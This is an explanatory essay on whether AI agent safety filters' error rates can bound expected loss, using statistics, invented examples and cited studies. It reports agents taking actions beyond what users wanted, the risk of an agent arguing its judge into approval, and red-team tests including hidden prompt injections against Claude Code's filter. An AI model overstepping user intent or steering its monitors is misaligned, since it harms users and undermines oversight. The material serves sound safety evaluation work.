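# Can verified error rates of a safety filter bound the expected loss from an autonomous agent?

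## Safety filters, their errors, and expected loss

A safety filter for an AI agent is a component that receives each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Researchers and vendors also call it a guardrail, gate, monitor or judge. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Some filter makers now publish how often their filters make mistakes. An operator or insurer might want to use these figures to calculate a ceiling on the average loss from running an agent, by combining the rate at which the filter lets harmful actions through with how often the agent proposes them and the most that each could cost. Whether the ceiling holds depends on what the published rates measure and how they were established.

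A hypothetical office agent at a mid-sized company edits customer records, pays suppliers and sends outside parties commitments such as price quotes and delivery dates. When told to settle the month's invoices, it reads the mailbox and the ledger and proposes paying a specific amount to a specific account. The filter receives this proposal and some of the context. The payment software makes the payment if and only if the filter allows it.

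The filter sits at this point because people can undo only some of these actions. A clerk can restore a wrongly edited record from a backup, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment. Once a customer has accepted a mistaken quote, the company may have to honour it or pay to get out of it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analyses a similar assistant for email and payments and places the check just before the irreversible step. Such steps seem to be a small part of what agents now do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by an agent to use a tool) from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. The percentages are rough because one of Anthropic's Claude models made these classifications with little information about the customers' wider systems.

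An agent can usually try again after a safety filter blocks its action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the filter returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The filters in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can also send corrective feedback, and they alert a human once the agent has used up its retries.

### Rules, judges and probabilities of harm

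The simplest filters apply written rules. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing them, in which each rule has a trigger, a set of conditions and a sequence of enforcement functions. These functions may substitute a predefined action or make the agent re-examine its plan. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that intercepts agents' requests at a gateway and checks them against fixed policies before granting access to a tool. For the invented office agent, a rule might cap the total it can pay to any one supplier in a day. Software can enforce this rule exactly because the request contains the recipient and the amount. Ray contrasts a spending cap with a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which only a fallible judge can apply because whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning.

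That judge is usually a language model. The one in *OSGuard* receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the candidate action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Model judges can cover harms that nobody has written a rule for, but their errors are hard to foresee. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to check individual steps and manually analyzes 575 of its mistakes, of which 307 were harmless cases that it flagged and 268 were harmful cases that it passed. The false flags came mostly from over-defensive judgments. The misses had more varied causes, and in 47 of them the risk had built up over several steps, though no single action looked bad by itself.

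Other designs output a probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that starts with a collection of theories about how the world works, each of which predicts how likely a given action is to cause harm. The filter uses observed data to judge how plausible each theory is. It then picks a cautious but plausible theory, the one with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm, and rejects the action if that theory's harm probability is too high. The paper proves that, given enough independent observations from a fixed source, this probability is at least as high as the harm probability under the true theory. The proof requires the true theory to be in the collection with some plausibility from the start, which is a demanding assumption outside a small model world. The filter in *Safety from Honesty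 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the output when acting raises the odds by more than a threshold.

*CORA* (2026), a filter for agents that operate mobile phones, gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1 and executes the action if the score is at or below a threshold. The score would be a probability only if it matched how often actions turned out harmful, for example if a fifth of the actions that scored 0.2 did. Errors can be counted either way, because the threshold turns any score into a decision to allow or block. Error rates are therefore defined the same way for a rule, a judge and a probability estimate.

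Products mix these designs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the filter for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The filter skips review for a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything and for edits to files inside the user's project. A model judge reviews everything else by reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the judge into a bad decision.

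In robotics, "safety filter" refers to a different device. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes it as modifying candidate actions that could lead a system to violate its constraints. These filters often use control barrier functions, which Choi examines in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025).

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one, and a two-by-two table can show both errors. In an invented example, the office agent proposes 100,000 actions in a year, of which 100 are harmful. The filter misses 5% of the harmful actions and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

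| | Filter blocks | Filter allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 95 | 5 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless proposals | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful proposals that the filter allows, here 5 out of 100. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless proposals that the filter blocks, here 999 out of 99,900. Each rate uses counts from only one row of the table. In probability notation, the miss rate is P(allow | harmful) and the false-alarm rate is P(block | harmless), where the bar means "given that the proposal is".

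People easily confuse the miss rate with the share of allowed actions that are harmful, P(harmful | allow), which is calculated down a column of the table. That share is 5 out of 98,906, or about 0.005%, a thousand times smaller than the miss rate. It is low for almost any filter because the agent seldom proposes a harmful action. Even with no filter, only 0.1% of the actions carried out would be harmful. *CORA* controls a third quantity, the share of all proposals that are both harmful and carried out. This is 5 out of 100,000, and it equals the exposure rate (how often the agent makes harmful proposals, 0.1% of actions) times the miss rate. If a new version of the agent made 1,000 harmful proposals a year and the filter still missed 5% of them, 50 would get through.

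A filter that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, but it also stops the office agent from paying any invoices. The designer picks a threshold between that extreme and no filter. For a judge with fixed information, a stricter threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Ray applies a classical statistical result from Neyman and Pearson to this choice. For each miss rate, there is a lowest false-alarm rate that any combination of judges using the same information can achieve, and only better information can lower it.

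Keeping a filter's miss rate low can mean blocking many harmless requests. Ray had 23 model judges score 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each judge's threshold by a statistical procedure meant to keep the miss rate below a target. With a 5% target, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything, largely because there were so few harmful examples. With a 10% target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. In a separate experiment, Ray tested a filter on an agent under attack. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the filter blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed dropped from 25.4% to 18.0%.

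Anthropic chose a point much nearer the other end for Claude Code. The first stage of its judge is quick and errs on the side of blocking. It blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use and missed 6.6% in a set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. A slower second stage rechecks only what the first blocked, so it can clear false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage let through. With both stages, the false-alarm rate is 0.4% and the miss rate is 17%. Of the invented office agent's 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would block about 8,490 harmless ones and pass 7 harmful ones, while the two together would block about 400 and pass 17. Using both stages is sensible for a programmer who would otherwise switch off every check, but it may well be the wrong choice for an agent that signs contracts.

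These rates depend on the workload and on which actions are counted, as well as on the filter. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Claude Code filter on 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The filter missed 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and see no contradiction between the figures. Part of the gap arises because they also counted actions that the filter's judge never receives. More than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which bypass the judge. On the 160 actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70.3%. The 81.0% figure is the relevant one for calculating loss, because a harmful edit causes damage whether the judge approved it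 or never received it.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average of the possible losses over a stated period of deployment, each weighted by its probability. It differs from the probability of any loss and from the worst possible loss. Two invented cases with the same 5% miss rate show how far apart these three quantities can be.

In the first case, the office agent proposes 100 harmful record edits in a year, and each one that gets through costs $200 to repair. On average 5 get through, so the expected loss is $1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. In the worst case all 100 get through and the company pays $20,000. In the second case, there is a 2% chance that the agent proposes one ruinous commitment during the year, worth $1 million to the other side. The chance that it both makes the proposal and gets it past the filter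 is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%. The expected loss is again $1,000, but the company will almost certainly lose nothing, and any loss will be $1 million. A large firm with many such agents might treat the two cases alike, but a small firm would be unwise to do so.

Much of the theory addresses the probability of harm but not its size. Ray's statistical guarantee limits the chance that an episode, one run of the agent on a task, contains any violation, so an episode with one violation counts the same as an episode with ten. Estimating monetary loss also requires assigning a cost to violations, so the calculation needs a loss cap, the most that one missed action of a given kind can cost.

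Published data on the severity of harm are seldom in monetary terms. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model graded flagged sessions for harm on a scale from 0 (a reversible change in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions under the automatic filter and in 6.3% of those where people approved actions by hand. A safety system had already selected these sessions, so the percentages cannot serve as rates for ordinary use, and the harm grades do not translate into dollars.

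Expected loss in this sense also leaves out losses from false alarms, such as the late fee that can follow when a filter blocks a payment to an honest supplier. An operator who considered only losses from missed harm would always prefer a filter that blocks everything. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats the balance between security and usefulness as critical for safety filters.

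### What "verified" can mean

An error rate is verified if it rests on a stated test or proof that someone other than the filter's maker can check. Several kinds of evidence meet this definition, and they support different conclusions.

The most common kind of error rate is an estimate from a labelled test. People or machines label a set of actions as harmful or harmless, the filter runs on them, and someone counts its errors. Anthropic's 17% is one such estimate. Its 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. Anthropic says the set is small because a case arises only when the agent attempts something dangerous in real work. A labelled test also covers only the kinds of failure that its makers found or thought of. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026)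 argues that testing alone cannot give the systematic assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance.

A proof that a filter enforces a written rule gives a stronger but narrower guarantee. Ray shows how a filter can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total and refusing exactly those payments that would break the cap, whatever the agent proposes. The miss rate against that rule is zero, and proving this doesn't require a test set. But the proof takes the rule and its inputs as given. If the office agent pays a fraudster a sum under the cap, the company loses the money even though the filter enforced the rule. Ray therefore restricts the word "certified" to enforcement relative to fixed conditions, or to a bound on risk under stated statistical assumptions, and disclaims "universal semantic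 safety".

The third sense is confirmation by an outside party. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code filter with synthetic cases, shared some of them so that Anthropic could strengthen it, and then tested it again with cases Anthropic had never received. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the rate on real traffic, because the cases were designed to find weaknesses. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with the filter on, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. The models resisted nearly every attack without the filter, so it had almost nothing to catch. The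 zero is therefore evidence about the agent and filter together, and hardly any evidence about the filter's miss rate.

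## The bound and the premises it needs

Expected loss depends as much on how often the agent proposes harm, which was seldom in Trajectory Labs' tests, as on the filter's miss rate. It also depends on how many actions the agent takes and how much each miss can cost. All of these differ between a record edit and a signed quote, so the calculation sorts actions into harm classes, groups that each have their own exposure rate, miss rate and loss cap. The bound is then:

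Expected loss ≤ the sum over harm classes of (number of actions × exposure rate × miss rate × loss cap)

In symbols, E[L] ≤ Σ N_k e_k m_k C_k, where k runs over the classes.

### Deriving the bound

A single action causes a loss only if it is harmful and the filter allows it. The probability of both is the exposure rate e times the miss rate m. When both happen, the loss is at most the cap C, so the expected loss from one action is at most e × m × C. Summing over the N actions in a class gives N × e × m × C, and summing over the classes gives the bound.

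The addition relies on linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The rule holds even when the quantities influence one another, so the agent's steps need not be independent. For example, with 100 harmful record edits in a month and the same invented 5% miss rate and $200 repair cost as before, usually between 1 and 9 edits get through if the misses are independent. If instead a single flaw in the filter lets all 100 through in one month out of twenty and none in the other nineteen, the company loses $20,000 in the bad month. The expected loss is $1,000 a month in both cases.

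In *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) also adds expected losses without assuming independence, and warns that dependence matters for every property of the total loss other than its mean. The equation requires that no loss be counted twice, but an upper bound does not. If two missed edits damage the same record and the company pays for one repair, the sum is too high but is still an upper bound.

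The bound holds even if some actions in a class are riskier than others, as long as the exposure rate is an average over the class and the miss rate is the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of harmful proposals. The number of actions must include any retries after a block.

### The office agent's monthly bound

In a fuller version of the example, the office agent proposes 111,000 actions a month in three classes. That figure and all the figures in this table are invented.

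| Harm class | Actions per month | Exposure rate | Miss rate | Expected misses | Loss cap | Bound per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record edits | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Payments | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.2 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Outside commitments | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 111,000 | | | 5.21 | | $12,000 |

Outside commitments make up less than 1% of the actions but 83% of the bound, even though the filter's miss rate is lowest for them. A single miss rate for the whole agent would hide how much the bound depends on them. Over all three classes, the filter misses 5.21 of 111 harmful proposals, or 4.69%. If its miss rate on commitments rose from 1% to 5%, the overall rate would rise only from 4.69% to 4.73%, while the bound would rise from $12,000 to $52,000. An operator therefore needs a separate miss rate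 for outside commitments, which are also the class with the fewest real cases to measure it on.

Anthropic likewise cautions that the reassuring averages in its data on tool calls can obscure the riskiest deployments.

### Five premises

The bound follows from the arithmetic only if five things are true.

1. Every action that can cause a loss passes through the filter and belongs to a listed class.
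2. The exposure rate in each class is no higher than the assumed value.
3. The miss rate in each class is no higher than the assumed value.
4. No missed action costs more than the loss cap of its class.
5. The values established in testing still hold in deployment.

The bound is a product, so an error in any factor carries over in full. If the true miss rate for commitments is ten times the assumed rate, the true figure for that class is ten times the calculated one. Uncertainty also accumulates across the factors. The invented agent needs six values, an exposure rate and a miss rate for each of three classes. If an operator has 95% confidence in each upper limit, the confidence that all six hold may be as low as 70%. To have 95% confidence in all six, the operator needs a little over 99% confidence in each.

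Premise 1 fails when actions bypass the filter, as file edits inside the project do in Claude Code. It also fails when several individually harmless steps together cause a loss, because the derivation attributes every loss to one action. *R-BED* adds the case of harm from behaviour that meets every stated requirement. If company policy requires the office agent to send each customer's full history with every quote, no test against that policy will classify the disclosure as harmful.

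Software can sort actions into classes by fixed rules. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses seven classes, including small payments, large payments and external commitments. The software checks each tool's specification to see whether an action moves money, binds an outside party or overwrites data, and whether anyone can reverse it. It applies the rules in a fixed order, so each action gets exactly one class. An action that both moves money and binds an outside party counts as an external commitment, because nobody can cancel another party's rights unilaterally. This is cautious, but it can inflate the bound. Chen's rules list an email recipient as an example of an outside party, so routine emails to customers could count as external commitments, the class with the invented agent's million-dollar cap.

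### How often the agent proposes harm

A miss rate contains no information about premise 2, because it can be the same for an agent that proposes one bad payment a year and one that proposes a hundred a day. Tests with planted harmful cases have the same limitation, since the tester decides how many to plant. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) sets out a check on expected loss that is close to the bound here. Srivastava accepts evidence about controls only from attempts planted in live operation. The share of actions that are unsafe attempts is still an assumption, which the check reports but does not test.

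An operator who knows nothing about exposure has to assume that every proposal could be harmful. With the same filter, the bound for the invented agent's outside commitments then rises from $10,000 to 1,000 × 1 × 1% × $1,000,000, or $10 million a month. Making the same assumption for all three classes raises the total from $12,000 to $12 million.

Exposure can jump this way even when the agent is not hostile. If somebody loads an outdated price list, every quote may be wrong until a person notices. Outsiders can also raise the rate by sending the agent misleading messages. *R-BED* treats the frequency of attempted misuse as responsive to the system and its controls, so a measured value applies only to the effort and version tested.

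Srivastava also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate what share of unsafe attempts controls must stop to keep the expected yearly loss within the limit an organisation accepts. In an invented refund system, 1% of actions are unsafe attempts, each costs $200 if it succeeds, and the organisation accepts an expected loss of $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss without any control is $219,000, so no control is necessary. At 1,644 cases a day, it is about $1.2 million, and controls must stop 75% of unsafe attempts. The system's 600 daily human reviews each catch 85% of the unsafe attempts they cover, but at this volume they cover only some of the cases and stop 31% of all unsafe attempts. A successful pilot at low volume would not have revealed this shortfall. The miss rate can therefore depend on the number of actions, at least when people do part of the checking.

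A limit on volume can partly replace a limit on exposure. If software limited the hypothetical agent to 50 outside commitments a month, the bound for that class would be $500,000 even if every commitment were harmful. That is still a lot of money, but calculating the bound doesn't require knowing what the agent will propose.

The exposure rate and the number of actions must use the same unit. *G-CARB* (2026), which studies harm that develops over an agent's run, proves that a low rate per step can coexist with a high expected loss per episode. Suppose 30% of 100-step episodes end in a single harmful action. The rate of harmful actions per step is then at most 1% in every episode. Padding a task with harmless steps lowers the rate per action but not the number of harmful proposals, and only the number affects the bound.

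### Estimating exposure from logs

The direct method is to have people label a sample of logged proposals from each class as harmful or harmless, then calculate the fraction that are harmful. This works well enough for common kinds of error, but a sample from the expensive class may contain almost no harmful proposals. At the assumed rate, the invented agent proposes one harmful commitment a month on average, and about 37% of months contain none. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in model testing, where two thousand trial runs typically produce no failures and so don't provide a failure rate.

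When a record contains no harmful cases, the upper limit it supports on the rate of harm falls slowly as the record grows. According to *R-BED*, it takes 2,995 harmless cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the invented agent, that means three months of commitments, all correctly labelled and none harmful. After only one such month, the limit is about 3 in 1,000, and the bound on expected loss from commitments is about $30,000 instead of $10,000. These counts assume that the cases are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a system is in heavy use.

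Collecting harmful cases from natural traffic to test the filter is also slow. Srivastava calculates that if 1% of actions are unsafe attempts, it takes 5,900 actions on average to collect 59 of them, and 7,211 actions to have a 95% chance of collecting that many. At one harmful commitment a month, the invented company would need about five years to collect 59.

Blocked proposals are the easiest to find in a log, but they are a poor guide to exposure. With an invented false-alarm rate of 1%, the filter would block about 11 of the office agent's 1,000 monthly commitments, of which 10 would be harmless. Reviewers can pick out the harmful one, but they won't see the harmful proposals that the filter missed. To account for those, the operator must divide the number of harmful proposals blocked by one minus the miss rate, so an error in the miss rate makes the exposure rate wrong too. Suppose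 an operator assumed Anthropic's 17% for an agent on which the filter really missed 81%, the figure Ji and colleagues found on their ambiguous tasks. The operator would estimate fewer than a quarter of the true number of harmful proposals, then multiply by a miss rate almost five times too low, so the estimated number of misses would be about a twentieth of the real one.

Labelling takes judgement even when people review everything. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) builds histories of errors from the logs of coding agents on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It drops a whole session if unresolved actions or claims prevent a complete record, and never treats an unknown stretch as free of errors. Some labels rest on evidence that appeared only after the error. Dropping sessions is reasonable for the paper's purpose of testing whether past errors help to predict new ones. But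 it could distort an exposure rate, because more may have gone wrong in the dropped sessions than in the others.

Large companies have far more data, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, as IT Brief UK reported. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. But many of the alerts came from employees deliberately provoking the agents, and the count excludes whatever the monitor missed. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its own sample of logs were evaluations, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

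Statistical methods can estimate the rate of a rare failure from fewer samples than direct counting would need. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics that breaks a rare event into a series of more common stages and multiplies their probabilities. If each of three stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the final event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and every stage is common enough to measure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate* instead deliberately makes a failure more frequent to estimate its original rate. Its estimate covers one specified failure at a given prompt. The office agent's exposure also depends on how often each situation arises, such as how many invoices carry altered bank details, which cannot be measured by sampling from the model.

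### Other ways to break down expected loss

Several published formulas have the same structure as the bound. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. They prove that the second factor equals the probability that the system carries out the failed output, if harm requires execution and always follows it. For an agent behind a filter, this probability is the miss rate. They also assume that the level of automation does not affect how often failures occur. *R-BED* drops this assumption and makes every factor conditional on the whole configured system.

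In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve system, adapt a banking formula. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share lost in a default, times the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the scope of what the agent may change without a human, and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The book rightly calls this expression conceptual, because multiplying the value at risk by a number of steps can give a loss larger than everything at risk.

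| Work | How often harm arises | What controls let through | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Probability of failure | Probability of harm given failure | Average severity |
| Srivastava, pilot framework | Actions × share that are unsafe attempts | Share not contained | Loss per escape |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Probability of harmful action | No separate factor | Severity × blast radius |
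| The bound | Actions × exposure rate | Miss rate | Loss cap |

The bound differs from the others mainly in its last factor, which is a cap on severity instead of an average. The cap makes the result a ceiling on expected loss rather than an estimate of it. An average also has to be taken over the harms that get through the filter. Suppose, in another invented case, that the office agent proposes 100 harmful payments. The filter stops 98 duplicate payments of $100 each and misses two frauds of $5,000 each. The average over all 100 is $198, which multiplied by two misses gives an estimated loss of $396, but the company has lost $10,000. Srivastava and Sah avoid this error by defining severity given that harm occurred, though an operator may have very few such cases from which to estimate it. A cap doesn't require this average, but it can be far too high. If a typical missed commitment cost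 $20,000, the $1 million cap would overstate that class's expected loss fiftyfold.

### What the average hides

In a typical month, the invented company would lose about $1,000, far less than $12,000, and all of it from record edits. But with one harmful commitment a month and a 1% miss rate, it has about a 1% chance each month of losing $1 million. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or roughly 11%. Even if they are not, the chance cannot exceed 12%, because the expected number of such losses in a year is 0.12.

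*R-BED* therefore distinguishes expected loss from two other kinds of measure. Stressed loss is the loss in a stated severe scenario, whatever its probability, and is used to judge whether the organisation could survive it. Tail measures describe the worst part of the distribution of losses. For example, expected shortfall is the average loss over a chosen worst percentage of cases. For the invented agent's commitments, it is $200,000 over the worst 5% of months and $1 million over the worst 1%. Srivastava recommends tail measures only where a defensible distribution of losses exists, and stress scenarios otherwise. This advice seems right for an agent whose exposure rate is estimated from one or two events.

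Some filters try to limit rare, large losses directly. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give each run of an agent a risk budget shared across its steps. Before a step, their system samples several possible outcomes, scores how harmful each would be and averages the scores, giving the worst outcomes more weight. It compares the result with what is left of the budget, so earlier risky steps leave less room for later ones. In one set of attacks on an agent using the model Llama3-70B, the success rate fell from 45.5% to 13.95%, but the experiment does not measure how large the remaining losses could be. The budget is in units of a risk score, not money, and the score comes partly from a model's judgement. A small sample will also usually miss an outcome that occurs once in a thousand cases.

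Chen borrows from insurance by giving each action a price, a cautious estimate of how much worse it could turn out than a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting a payment for a person to approve. The system carries out the action only if the price fits within a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses it. The reserve is meant to cover the losses in each individual run, not just the average loss, except with a small total probability of error. If the price of an outside commitment were its full $1 million cap and the reserve were $50,000, the office agent would have to send every commitment to a human. The automatic system could then no longer cause the rare catastrophe, but it also could not make any commitments on its own.

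In a live test with three models and a real database, Chen's system prevented all realised loss at a low reserve, but at that setting it also refuses much of what the agent proposes. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority differed 22-fold across four environments, so a figure from one deployment is a poor guide to another. The system pre-approves payments below a fixed limit at a price of zero, so they do not affect the reserve.

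Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention can keep the tail risk of irreversible harm within a limit. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A filter placed before the action is meant to intercept it, so the result applies most directly to monitoring after the fact. Their analysis of many agents built on one model is more relevant to filters, because a shared weakness leaves a level of tail risk that adding more agents does not reduce. Suppose 100 companies ran the invented office agent, each with one harmful commitment a month and the same 1% miss rate. Their combined expected loss from commitments would be at most $1 million a month, whether or not the misses coincided. If a single shared flaw caused all the misses, 99 months in 100 would have no such loss, and the remaining month could cost $100 million.

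## Verifying a miss rate for each class of harm

The $10,000 monthly bound on the hypothetical office agent's outside commitments assumes that the filter misses 1% of the harmful ones. An operator can check the 1% figure by running the filter on commitments that experts have labelled as harmful and counting the misses. A filter with a much higher miss rate could pass a small test by luck, so the operator needs to know how high the true rate could be, given the result.

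### What a finite test supports

Suppose the filter blocks all n harmful test cases. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value of m at which that probability is 5%. A filter with a higher miss rate would block all n cases less than 5% of the time. The limit is 4.9% for 60 cases and 1% for 299. A good approximation is 3/n.

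The formula assumes that the cases are independent draws from the harmful proposals the filter will receive in use, and that every label is correct. If several cases are near copies of one another, for example, 60 cases may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

With one harmful commitment a month and a loss cap of $1 million, the office agent's bound for that class is about $49,000 a month after 60 cases without a miss. Supporting the original $10,000 bound takes 299 cases without a miss. Collecting that many from live traffic would take about 25 years, so people would have to write most of the test cases, and the result would depend on how closely those cases resemble real ones.

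If the filter misses some of the cases, the upper limit (the Clopper–Pearson limit) is the miss rate at which that many misses or fewer would have a probability of 5%. With 60 cases, the limit is 4.9% for no misses, 7.7% for one and 10.1% for two. Supporting a miss rate of at most 1% takes 299 cases with no misses, or 473 with one. An operator can't avoid this by repairing the filter and running the same cases again, because the engineers who repaired it had already seen them.

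### The cost of the remaining doubt

The 95% describes how often the method would give a correct upper limit if the test were repeated many times, not the probability that this filter's miss rate is below 4.9%. Expected loss is an average over everything uncertain, including the miss rate, so anyone who wants a single dollar figure has to decide how to account for the possibility that the miss rate is above 4.9%.

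One cautious approach is to assume a 5% probability that the limit is false. In that case the filter could miss every harmful commitment, at a cost of up to $1 million a month. This possibility can contribute as much as 5% of $1 million, or $50,000, to the expected monthly loss, which is more than the $48,700 from the limit itself. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a bound of about $96,000 a month.

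Raising the confidence level lowers this total at first. At 98% confidence, the limit from the same 60 cases rises to 6.3%, but the remaining 2% doubt adds at most $20,000, so the total falls to about $82,000, close to the lowest possible with 60 cases. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is 10.9% and the total rises to about $110,000.

These totals are pessimistic, since a filter that misses everything could not have blocked 60 harmful cases in a row. A Bayesian calculation accounts for this by starting from stated beliefs and updating them on the evidence. If every miss rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible before the test, the average miss rate after 60 cases without a miss is 1 in 62, or 1.6%, and the expected loss from commitments is at most about $16,000 a month. To use this smaller figure, the operator must defend the starting belief.

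### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

The binomial limit applies to a filter whose threshold was fixed before the test. Conformal risk control instead uses labelled cases to choose the threshold, a step called calibration. It requires the calibration cases and the next case in use to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but so can some dependent cases.

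*CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, restates the general theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Each case has a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. For each setting, the method adds up the losses on the n calibration cases, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. It then picks the least strict setting whose result is no higher than the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most the target.

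For a filter's miss rate, the calibration cases are all harmful, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block. The quantity to keep below the target is therefore (misses + 1)/(n + 1). Ray uses an equivalent recipe based on ranks:

1. A judge gives each of the n harmful cases a risk score.
2. The operator multiplies n + 1 by the target miss rate and rounds down to a whole number k.
3. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the filter blocks every proposal that scores at or above it.
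4. If k is 0, the filter blocks everything.

With 60 harmful commitments and a 5% target, 61 × 0.05 is 3.05, so the threshold is the third-lowest score. If no scores are tied, the filter misses two of the calibration cases, and (2 + 1)/61 is 4.9%. A looser threshold with three misses would give 4/61, or 6.6%, which exceeds the 5% target.

This works because the next harmful commitment is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when ranked with the other 60. The filter misses it only if it ranks among the lowest three, which has probability 3/61. This holds however good or bad the scores are. A judge that cannot tell harmful from harmless proposals still meets the target, but only by blocking a great many harmless ones.

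Even with no misses among n harmful cases, the quantity cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). If the target is below this floor, the only permissible filter of this kind blocks everything. A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 harmful cases, and a 1% target at least 99. The table compares the floor with the binomial limit. The dollar figures are for the invented agent's outside commitments.

| Harmful cases, none missed | 95% upper limit | Monthly bound from the limit | Conformal floor | Monthly bound from the floor |
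|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 14.6% | $146,000 | 5.0% | $50,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | $48,700 | 1.6% | $16,400 |
| 99 | 3.0% | $29,800 | 1.0% | $10,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | $10,000 | 0.33% | $3,300 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 0.033% | $330 |

To limit the probability of any miss in a whole episode, an operator can divide the target probability by the number of steps and use the result as the target for each step. Ray proves that this is enough. For a 5% target over 20 steps, each step gets a target of 0.25%, which takes at least 399 harmful cases. In a simulation of 20-step episodes with a 5% target, the actual rate was 4.9%. The operator can instead calibrate on whole episodes. A 5% target would then take at least 19 episodes, but they would have to be exchangeable with the episodes in deployment.

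### An average over calibrations

The conformal figures in the table are about a third of the binomial ones because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of calibration cases the operator might have drawn. Some of those sets would lead to a good threshold and some to a bad one.

If many companies each draw their own 60 harmful commitments at random and set their own threshold for a 5% target, the average of their filters' true miss rates is at most 5%. But if the scores have no ties, about 42% of the companies get a filter whose true miss rate is above 5%. No company can tell from its own calibration whether its filter is one of these.

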